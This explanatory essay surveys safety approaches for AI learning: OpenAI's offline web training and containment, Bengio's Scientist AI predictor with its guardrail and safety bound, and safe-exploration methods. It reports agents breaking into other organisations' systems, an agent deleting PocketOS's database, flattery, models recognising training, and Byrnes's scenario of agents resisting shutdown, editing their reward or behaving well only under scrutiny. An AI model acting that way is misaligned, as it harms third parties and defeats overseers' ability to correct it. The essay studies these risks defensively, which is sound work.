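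People's behaviour is harder to simulate than a floor. The simplest way to put traffic into a driving simulator is to replay recorded cars along the paths they took. This works as long as the learner drives roughly as the original driver did. If the learner brakes where that driver kept going, the replayed car behind doesn't slow down and runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the learner is punished for a safe action. Engineers can replace the recordings with learned models of drivers who react, but those models can learn confounded patterns, as in the example of the horn.

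### OpenAI's stored web

The most prominent use of a stored copy is to replace the live internet. On October 23, 2026, after an agent in training had got online the month before, OpenAI announced that it now trained all its most advanced models without live internet access. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rule will stay until better safeguards exist.

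According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Nach Hacks*, OpenAI explained that its models still have to learn how to look things up online and use web applications. The company therefore built what it calls an offline world. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026) quotes its description of a "vast set of indexed and cached web content" and also mentions simulated versions of the internet. Models search this collection, open pages and practise tasks on websites, and nothing they do there reaches the sites' owners. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026) adds that all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning now works this way, and that most evaluations also run without access to the live internet.

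Staff need outside connections to run and monitor the experiments, so the computers are not completely cut off, and OpenAI has to keep the models from using the connections that exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, lists containment as the main safeguard during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central order can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. In September, the job kept running for about two and a half hours after staff started looking into the alert. Even in 35 seconds, a thousand agents that each take 500 actions an hour would take almost 4,900 more actions.

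### What the stored web costs

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much ability is lost by switching from the live web to a stored copy. According to a TechCrunch article carried by Ammon News, it remains to be seen whether the stored web works as well. In August, two months before it announced the offline world, OpenAI reported delays caused by earlier security measures. A significant number of its computing jobs were then still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. These delays therefore don't show the effect of the stored web itself.

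Employees of AI companies had argued that isolation was close to infeasible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that keeping data centres separate from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. He doubted that the safety benefits were large enough to justify one company doing this alone. An OpenAI security engineer pointed out that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. These are good arguments against disconnecting everything, but they apply less to what OpenAI did, which was to block its models from the live web while researchers stayed connected.

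Constantin reports that Anthropic took a related step two weeks earlier, on October 9, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's rule covers tests of a model, whereas OpenAI's covers training by trial and error. Models from Google and Meta had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, so the problem that led to these rules extends beyond the two companies that adopted them.

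### A copy that cannot answer back

A stored copy of the web works well in place of the live one when a model only reads. Opening an encyclopedia article doesn't change it, so the model sees what it would have seen on the live page the day the copy was made. The copy goes out of date, but a model that is learning to search can practise just as well on last month's news.

Storing pages works much less well when the model's action is supposed to change something. A booking form with ten questions and five possible answers to each can be filled in almost 10 million ways, and each might lead to a different reply. No archive holds all those replies, so a program has to work them out, which turns the stored page into a simulator with all of a simulator's weaknesses. For example, it may accept a date that the real hotel would refuse. The reply to an email sent to a stranger is even harder to simulate,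 because it depends on a person.

The missing replies also matter for safety. On the live web, a model that submits the same form 50 times may be blocked, and someone may complain. In the copy, nobody is annoyed and no server slows down, so training won't discourage the 49 extra submissions unless the designers add a penalty. The model could therefore learn habits that would cause harm on the live web.

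A model could also learn to treat every website as a practice site. In the accident at the testing firm Irregular, a model attacked a real site as if it were part of the exercise. More practice on realistic copies might make this mistake more likely, though no one has measured this.

OpenAI's November document separates research, internal use and public release into stages. After the research stage, OpenAI relies on alignment tests, monitoring and protections against misuse. Any booking a released model makes on the live web is real, and the hotel may respond in a way that the stored copy never did.

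## Predictors that never act

Training on OpenAI's stored copy of the web keeps a model off other people's websites while it learns, but the finished model still acts. Some researchers would prefer a predictor, a system that only outputs the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Weather models already work this way. Their forecasts can be wrong, but nobody worries that the models have preferences about the weather.

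The most detailed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve coauthors proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that June to build the system. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: the means to affect the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. The design limits the first two and aims to maximize intelligence. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave the formal argument for its safety in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

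Bengio and his coauthors think that language models pick up unintended goals in two ways. Human writing is full of ambition, deceit and self-preservation, and a model trained to continue it may learn to imitate them. Developers then reward the model for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to manipulate them, as ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 showed. Scientist AI changes both the data and the training signal.

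### Recording who said what

Before training, software turns each source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record only that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

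The central component, the Predictor, then has to account for what people wrote. Whenever a record contains a claim, training makes the Predictor estimate the probability that the claim is true, because its truth is one possible reason why somebody made it.

Suppose a leaflet says that a supplement prevents colds, and the probability that it does is 20% to begin with. The seller would have printed the leaflet either way, so the leaflet leaves the probability at 20%. Now a laboratory reports that the supplement works. If it would report this 80% of the time for a supplement that works and 10% of the time for one that doesn't, the probability rises to:

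(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

A model trained only to continue text might repeat whichever claim it had seen more often.

This kind of calculation, applied to the whole dataset, gives the target of training, the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is a starting distribution that favours simpler causal explanations, D_n is the dataset, y is the statement being assessed, and x is its context. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

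Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it reports this posterior without regard to the effects of reporting it. An honest answer can still be wrong, and it can't resolve questions that the data leave open. If the hospital records don't show how sick the patients were, the Predictor should divide its probability between two explanations, that the drug helps but went to the sickest patients, or that it harms and doctors gave it out at random.

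Much of this is still a specification, since the 2026 paper lists what the conversion of sources must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The paper also assumes that the Predictor will learn what "X is true" means in fields where the data contain almost only claims, such as people's motives. Its reason is that one fact can explain many separate claims by different people in different languages. This is plausible for the boiling point of water, but a popular myth is harder because copying also explains why so many people repeat it, and the Predictor would have to work out which explanation applies. Bengio and colleagues present the assumption as something to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations of a question.

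### Training that ignores consequences

Cursor adjusts its coding model according to what users do with the model's suggestions. Under consequence-invariant training, developers can't do this, because they never use the real effects of a system's outputs to change the system or to choose between versions of it. They may penalize the Predictor for departing from the posterior on a fixed dataset, but not for what happened after somebody read its answer.

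LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the danger with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to forecast Brazil's results. His easiest way to be right is to predict a defeat and then play badly. A predictor rewarded in training for accuracy about events it could influence would have the same incentive.

The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks. Developers may also add those effects to a later dataset as ordinary records and train a new version on it. The Predictor's answers then slowly influence its training data, but the records serve as evidence about the world, not as a score for the Predictor. A business would find it hard to keep the rule against selecting on consequences. A company that replaced one version with another because customers complained about its forecasts would break the rule, even if its training code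 made no reference to customers.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. If the past makes two futures equally likely, such as a coin landing heads or tails next year, the training process must treat a predictor the same way as the counterpart obtained by swapping those futures everywhere. A process that favoured predictors whose answers lead to heads would fail this condition, because after the swap it would favour tails.

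The symmetry protects against some kinds of steering better than others. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't pull the number towards 10 from both sides without pulling it just as hard towards −10, but it could pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues add that the condition is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule is still open.

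### Forecasts that make themselves true

In performative prediction, people act on a prediction and so change the chance of what it predicts. Suppose a well-known predictor publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it is 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 95%. Only forecasts of 5% and 95% would be accurate. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even though publishing the 95% forecast would probably ruin the bank.

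The problem gets worse if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a bank run has a 30% chance of happening if the forecast is 30%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error would be 0.21 for the 30% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training on real outcomes would therefore favour the forecast that makes a run much more likely.

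Consequence-invariant training removes that pressure but still leaves two accurate answers to choose from. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an intervention. The Predictor estimates the chance of a run if the system were to publish a given number q, and q is consistent if:

q = Q(run | do(forecast = q))

Q stands for the Predictor's estimate. Ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, looks for values that satisfy the equation. If it finds several, it picks one by a written rule that people can audit, such as choosing the value with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, it would publish 5%.

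Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once it is published. If a forecast below 50% for a traffic jam brings everyone onto the road and raises the chance of a jam to 90%, while a higher forecast keeps them at home and lowers it to 10%, every forecast is wrong by at least 40 points. The scaffold can then publish one of the forecasts with the smallest error, or publish nothing.

Under this reply, a written rule makes the choice instead of the network, where nobody could see it. That is an improvement, but the rule now determines what happens to the bank. If each of two accurate election forecasts would help a different candidate, the aim of avoiding harm gives little guidance, and staying silent may also help one of them. The Predictor must also account for how people respond to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and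 adding the results to the dataset. The Predictor would receive those results passively, but its developers would have to run the experiments.

### Withholding an answer

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it compares the probability of some harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

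The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the answer would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. With a threshold of 0.1, an answer could raise a small risk by only about a tenth of its original value.

Small increases can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.1 and the increases added together, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. It has to assume that even the ideal posterior, behind the same guardrail, would stay within this limit. It also assumes that silence is the safe option, as Liaw and Plaut did for learners that abstain. Silence may not be safe when, for example, a doctor needs an answer within a minute.

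### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from random weights and involves chance throughout, so it could in principle end with a predictor that hides risks. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe. Their theorem limits the probability of getting one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

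The definitions of the two factors group all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most 0.1%. Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell (here, one in a million), and training multiplies it by at most C_bad (here, 1,000). Because the limit C_bad × R_shell holds in every band, it also holds for the average over bands.

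So the mathematics is simple, and the argument depends on whether both factors are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous share would be:

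0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't claim that errors are independent. But the same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors often share a cause. If 1% of predictors had one general fault, such as underrating slow emotional harm, and that fault caused all 10,000 misjudgments, 1% of predictors would be dangerous. An appendix to the paper similarly acknowledges that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely without changing their loss.

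The authors argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points towards harm. Reaching a difficult goal usually takes feedback on progress, which this training doesn't provide. Dangerous predictors could become more common only through an accidental link with something that training does respond to. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but the authors don't prove that it is small. A finite C_bad could still be large enough to make the bound useless. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were a million, the bound would be 100%.

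Nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. Networks with random weights rarely predict well, so sampling them would reveal little about the low-loss bands where training ends. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics and searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

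### Goals that nobody trained for

A network might pursue goals even though no reward taught it to. People dispute this in the comments on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objects that the post imagines an agent already trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas engineers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations. The reply is that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

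Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* replies that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. This reply is incomplete, because accurate predictors also fill a tiny part of that space, and training finds them by pushing towards accuracy. If having goals helped a network to predict, the same push would also favour goal-directed networks. They would then make up a larger share of the low-loss bands, and R_shell could be large.

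The 2026 paper also distinguishes modeling people's goals, which a network must do to predict their behavior, from acting on those goals. It argues that a hidden goal that affected the Predictor's reasoning should show up in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could read it. If the goal affected only the answers, the Predictor would have to make many coordinated departures from the posterior, which training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues admit that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words. They claim only a partial solution to the problem of getting a model to report such beliefs, known as "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

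The penalty is strongest when the departures are common in training. A network that misjudged only a few rare questions would be penalized only slightly, so training has to give enough weight to questions about harm. The paper requires this, so someone must foresee roughly which questions those are.

### Mistakes, misuse and missing tests

The argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops harmful aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people's misuse of accurate answers, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They also exclude attacks through manipulated data or questions, and interactions between several Predictors.

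The definition of a dangerous predictor relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, so it excludes a broad range of honest mistakes. A Predictor trained on medical records from before 1998 might have predicted that hormone therapy protects the heart. If the data supported that prediction, recommending the therapy to millions of women would not have made the Predictor dangerous in the paper's sense.

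There appears to be no published test of the Predictor yet. LawZero's research page describes one experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers masked the models' internal activity on one sentence, or added noise to it, the models could often identify the sentence. Developers sometimes use such masking in training, so a model might learn to recognize when it is in training. That would matter for any system with hidden goals, but the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI avoids having such goals. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

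### People who act on the answers

A predictor's advice still leads to interventions when people follow it. If a predictor overestimates the safety of a drug dose and a thousand hospitals use that dose, patients suffer the same harm as if a machine had given the injections.

The guardrail partly addresses this problem by estimating what people will do with an answer before releasing it. But it relies on the same Predictor that may have made the original mistake. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

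A better reply is that a person decides whether to act on a predictor's answer. A doctor can ask a colleague or start with one patient, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted the database before anyone could object. This protection lasts only as long as people really decide. A hospital that lets software carry out every recommendation rated above 95% has made the predictor part of an agent.

### Tools and agents

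Commercial pressure favours that step. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only inform people will lose to systems that act, partly because waiting for a person to approve and carry out each action is slow and expensive. He also argued that acting helps a system think and learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which calculation to run next and which experiment to try, and reinforcement learning can improve all these choices.

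The first reason has held up well. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents, and they kept selling them after those agents had broken into other organizations' computers. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio accepted that people want agents and said he had overemphasized the absence of agency when presenting his idea.

He gave two answers. In the short term, the Predictor can serve as a guardrail for agents that other companies have trained, by estimating the harm an action might cause and blocking it if the risk is too high. In this role it does not have to compete with agents. Later, the scaffold could itself become an agent by asking the Predictor which action would achieve a user's goal safely. Suppose the task is to repair a database:

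| Action | Predicted chance of success | Predicted chance of permanent data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it and rebuild | 95% | 10% |
| Repair it in place | 80% | 0.1% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% |

If the scaffold is limited to a 1% chance of data loss, it repairs the database in place. People can read both the goal and the limit, and the network that supplies the numbers has no goal of its own.

The risk arises when the scaffold searches through many plans. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a search that covers 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. A policy trained in a world model exploits the model's mistakes in the same way. The bound relies on dangerous errors requiring coordination inside the Predictor, but a search can do harm through isolated errors by finding plans that trigger them. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can give guarantees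 for an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research, and the July paper's guarantee doesn't cover them.

As for Branwen's second reason, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to search databases, run code and call other tools. A component that learns which tool to call may be rewarded only for bringing the Predictor's estimates closer to the posterior, never for effects in the world. This would preserve some of the advantage of choosing one's own data, but measuring how much would require a large system of this kind.

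Bengio thinks his approach could be more capable as well as more honest. When Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in it, he replied that they didn't yet understand the idea and that competition kept them making small changes to their current methods. Both may be true, but companies would also ignore a design that was simply worse. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, while building a model to rival the best would cost billions. Critics doubt that Scientist AI could arrive in time to matter.

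### Answers that no record contains

A predictor that can't experiment may also lack the data it needs. *SciPredict* tested how well language models from January 2026 or earlier could predict the results of scientific experiments. Their accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence.

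The second result is more troubling for Scientist AI, because the guardrail needs a predictor that estimates its own uncertainty accurately. But the result is weak evidence against the design, since it comes from ordinary language models whose developers had not trained them towards a Bayesian posterior. On a question that only an experiment can settle, better calibration would make the predictor's uncertainty estimate more accurate but would not supply the missing experimental result.

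The Predictor could then estimate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty the most. People would still do the acting, by running that experiment and adding the result to the next dataset. But the first patients to take an untested drug run the same risk whether a doctor or a predictor proposed the trial. The guardrail can estimate that risk only from data that existed before the trial.

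## Starting from passive data and intervening sparingly

A predictor can suggest an experiment, but someone still has to run it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems should run many more experiments themselves. Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, and their paper is the best-known case for learning by acting.

### The case for experience

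Silver and Sutton think that imitating people can make a system competent, but probably not superhuman in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. Most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be, and it doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Human ratings are also limiting, because if an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system can't learn that an idea the expert disliked would have worked. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that act for months or years and are rewarded for measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material.

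Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that practice can take a system beyond its human examples. It is much weaker evidence that the practice has to happen in the real world, because a wrong proof harms nobody and the proof checker is in effect a perfect simulator, which medicine lacks.

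Silver and Sutton also point out that a system trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and that people got past such ideas by experimenting. But a system can learn the results of such experiments from recent journals. The drawback is that people choose those experiments and run them at human speed, so a learner has to wait for answers to questions that nobody has tested.

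Silver and Sutton accept that autonomous agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to step in, but they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour distresses people and change it. Developers could also correct a faulty reward gradually, before an agent rewarded for making paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They add that AI may improve itself more slowly because real experiments take time. Drug trials do take time, but agents can also do harm quickly, as when one deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

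Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such agents are coming but expects the gradual correction of rewards to fail. Developers now train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Suppose they reward a fitness assistant for the steps on a user's tracker, and it attaches the tracker to a paint shaker. They can fix that reward and try again. But if an agent plans to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward, the correction comes too late. A capable enough planner would also plan around being switched off. No one has tested this prediction on agents as capable as those Byrnes has in mind. The narrower point, that trial and error can't correct a mistake that prevents further trials, doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

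The argument for learning from experience doesn't require a learner to start with no knowledge, and AlphaProof started with some. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes a more extreme approach at Silver's company, with no pre-training and no human data. In a simulator, the only drawback is the computing time this takes, but in the real world such a learner would have to discover by accident dangers that are already listed in instruction manuals.

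### How many experiments a causal graph needs

Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 16 variables in a factory directly affect which others. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments this can take. In each experiment, the engineer sets some variables to random values, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and observes the rest.

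What an experiment shows about two variables, A and B, depends on which of them the engineer randomizes:

- If only A, the result shows whether A directly affects B. If it doesn't, B may still affect A.
- If neither, the result shows whether the two have a direct link, but not always its direction.
- If both, the result shows nothing about the link between them.

Every pair therefore needs one experiment that randomizes just one of the two, and a second that randomizes either only the other or neither.

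If the engineer can randomize only one variable at a time, 16 variables require 15 experiments in the worst case. With only 14 experiments, the engineer would leave at least two variables unrandomized and might not find out which of them affects the other.

Randomizing many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. The engineer can number the 16 variables in binary, from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment randomizes the eight variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomizes those whose second digit is 1, and so on for four experiments. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for any two variables, at least one experiment randomizes one but not the other. But every experiment randomizes variable 1111, so none can show whether anything affects it. A fifth round, in which the engineer only observes, solves this problem.

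In general, N variables take N − 1 experiments one at a time, or log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, with no limit on how many the engineer randomizes at once. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 against 10. If an experiment can randomize at most k variables, and k is less than half of N, the number is:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k)

For 16 variables and a limit of four, this gives 3 + 4 = 7 experiments.

Existing records might supply the passive round, in which case an engineer with good records of the factory would need only four new experiments instead of five. If the engineer randomizes one variable at a time, records don't reduce the number of experiments in the worst case, because the engineer still has to randomize 15 of the 16 variables.

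A plan with fewer experiments can be more dangerous if each experiment randomizes more variables at once. The one-at-a-time plan randomizes 15 variables in all, each on its own. The four large experiments randomize 32, eight at a time. Eight on/off switches have 256 possible combinations, and one of these may turn on the gas while the igniter is off.

Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the way the data were selected introduces no bias. They also assume that each experiment shows exactly which variables are statistically independent. In practice that may take thousands of measurements, so five experiments on patients could involve a great many people. The experiments also produce only a graph, which shows that a valve affects the pressure but not by how much. If the graph is right and complete, though,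 the engineer can calculate the size of each effect from ordinary records.

### Practice within a budget for harm

A learner that only has to find a good policy does not need the full graph. It can start from a cautious policy, learned from records or in a simulator, and test only departures from it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called SOOPER.

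SOOPER counts harm separately from reward, so a high reward can't make up for an accident. Designers assign a cost to each harmful event, such as 1 for a collision, and set a budget for the average total cost of a run. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a cautious policy that should stay within the budget even if the real world differs somewhat from the records or the simulator.
2. Train several models of how the world responds to actions, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty.
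3. Train a bolder policy inside these models, with a bonus for reaching uncertain situations.
4. Run the bolder policy in the real world, but check each action first. If it fails the check, let the cautious policy act instead.
5. Add the new data to the old and repeat from step 2.

An action passes the check in step 4 if:

cost so far + estimated cost from here < budget

The second term estimates the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the run, with a penalty added for uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has already cost 3. If the models' predictions for a sharp turn differ and the estimate is 8, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over. As the car learns more from driving nearby, the estimate might fall to 5, which would bring the total to 8 and allow the car to try the turn.

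Training also steers the bolder policy away from these takeovers. An imagined run ends when the cautious policy would step in, and the bolder policy is credited only with a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. In a test without this feature, costs stayed high in two tasks.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every round of practice stays within the budget, including the first. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as long as the world is regular enough to learn from limited data. Both proofs assume that the cautious policy is safe and that the models' margins of error are right. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the passive data or simulator behind the first policy. If a hidden confounder made a dangerous action look safe in the records, the cautious policy might take it.

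The guarantee also limits only the average cost, so a single run can still end in a crash. The learner starts afresh after each run, so the proof doesn't cover traps, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. In some of them, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting vases or entering hazard zones. SOOPER kept the highest recorded cost within the budget on all five tasks, and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. These costs are averages, usually over 128 runs, so staying within the budget doesn't mean there were no collisions.

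In another simulated task, the robot had to reach a smaller goal than the one its cautious policy had trained on. Learners that started their new policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 runs, even with a safe policy to fall back on. SOOPER did much better by starting from the earlier policy. Passive data or simulated practice can thus make real practice safer and reduce how much is needed.

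The method also worked on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Practice on the real car roughly doubled the reward of a policy trained in a simulator, while the average cost stayed within the budget. In a second experiment, the cautious policy was trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and practice on the real car again improved on it considerably without exceeding the budget. This comes close to measuring what practice adds to recordings alone, but the recordings were of the simulator-trained policy, not a human expert. Recordings of a better driver might have left less room for improvement.

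### A backup controller

SOOPER's cautious policy does the same job as the bolder one, but less well. A backup controller can instead have a simpler task, such as keeping a robot upright. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of backup in simulation. Designers define a safe region by the height and tilt of the robot's body. When the robot leaves this region, the backup takes over and tries to bring it back. The region starts small and grows during training.

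When the backup takes over, the learner might be rewarded or penalized for actions it didn't choose. SafeExplorer therefore adjusts the policy directly only for the learner's own actions. It separately trains the learner to copy the backup, using only successful recoveries.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without a backup. The falls are averages over ten training runs, except those in the last column, which happened once, while the backup itself was learning:

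| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves in a flat plane) | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
| Go1 (model of a commercial four-legged robot) | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

With a backup already available, SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21. If we count all the backup's own falls against one training run, the factors drop to 21, 2 and 2.8. Most of the remaining falls on Ant and Go1 happened while the backup was learning. Those falls do no damage if the backup learns in a simulator, and they matter less if many training runs share one backup. With 40 runs sharing it, the factors rise to 200, 29 and 18.

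A poor backup can be worse than none. On Ant, a simulated robot, about 9% of the backup's takeovers ended in a fall. With two other methods that used the same backup, the robot fell more than 50,000 times on average, compared with 37,600 with PPO, and hardly learned to walk. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that these learners kept returning to dangerous positions because they never learned to avoid them unaided. With weak backups for another simulated robot, falls were about three times as common as with PPO. The team recommends first testing a backup from positions in which the robot would otherwise fall.

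Each training run in these experiments used 44 to 111 hours of simulated movement, far more than would be practical on most real robots. A backup controller also works only if danger can be defined and the controller can act in time to prevent it. Height and tilt are good measures of danger for a walking robot, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an agent on the internet, where a controller can't undo harm such as a leaked password.

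### Stages, as in drug trials

Even if a method can limit how often a learner makes mistakes, people still have to limit how many others each mistake affects. Drug developers do this by testing in phases.

Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Doctors start with low doses and raise them step by step to find one that people tolerate. Starting low makes it more likely that a bad reaction will be mild and temporary. Doctors also wait between dosing one early volunteer and the next. In 2006, staff in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six men about ten minutes apart, and all six suffered organ failure. A longer wait after the first man could have spared the other five.

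Phase 2 gives the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients with the illness, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. This stops many useless drugs before thousands of people take them. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a standard treatment or placebo in a randomized trial of hundreds or thousands of patients, because the earlier phases are too small to measure its benefits reliably. After approval, phase 4 looks for harms that are rare or slow to appear.

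The numbers explain why the groups grow gradually. If n people take a drug and none suffers serious harm, the highest risk p that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

After 30 people have been treated without harm, the risk could still be 10%. After 300 it could be 1%, and after 3,000, 0.1%. Going straight from 30 people to 3,000 could therefore harm about 300, while treating a group of 300 first would limit the likely harm to about 30 before doctors noticed.

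Trial organizers also write stopping rules before they see any results, because researchers who hope that a drug works may otherwise explain away early signs of harm. The Women's Health Initiative ended its trial of combined hormones about three years early, after breast cancer cases passed a limit set in advance.

Developers can test an AI agent in a similar way. They might first let it only read a company's files, then let it make changes that staff can undo, and only later let it delete anything. Each stage would involve a few users. A program would have to enforce the stopping rule, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a committee can meet.

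The comparison with drug trials fails partly because a drug stays the same from phase 1 to phase 3, whereas a learning system changes between stages. If Cursor releases a new version of its coding model every five hours, a month of safe use is evidence about more than a hundred slightly different models. Developers could freeze each version while they test it, but the system would then learn more slowly.

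An agent can cause a large accident even if few people use it. One patient's bad reaction to a pill normally affects only that patient, but a single agent can attack many companies or pass a harmful method to other agents. Limiting what an agent can reach therefore matters more than limiting how many people use it.

Being in a trial doesn't change how a pill works. But if Byrnes is right, a capable agent with the wrong goals might behave well while it has few users and strict limits, so we could learn little about the later stages from the early ones.

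Finally, unlike people who join a drug trial, the organizations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in 2026 had not agreed to take the risk.
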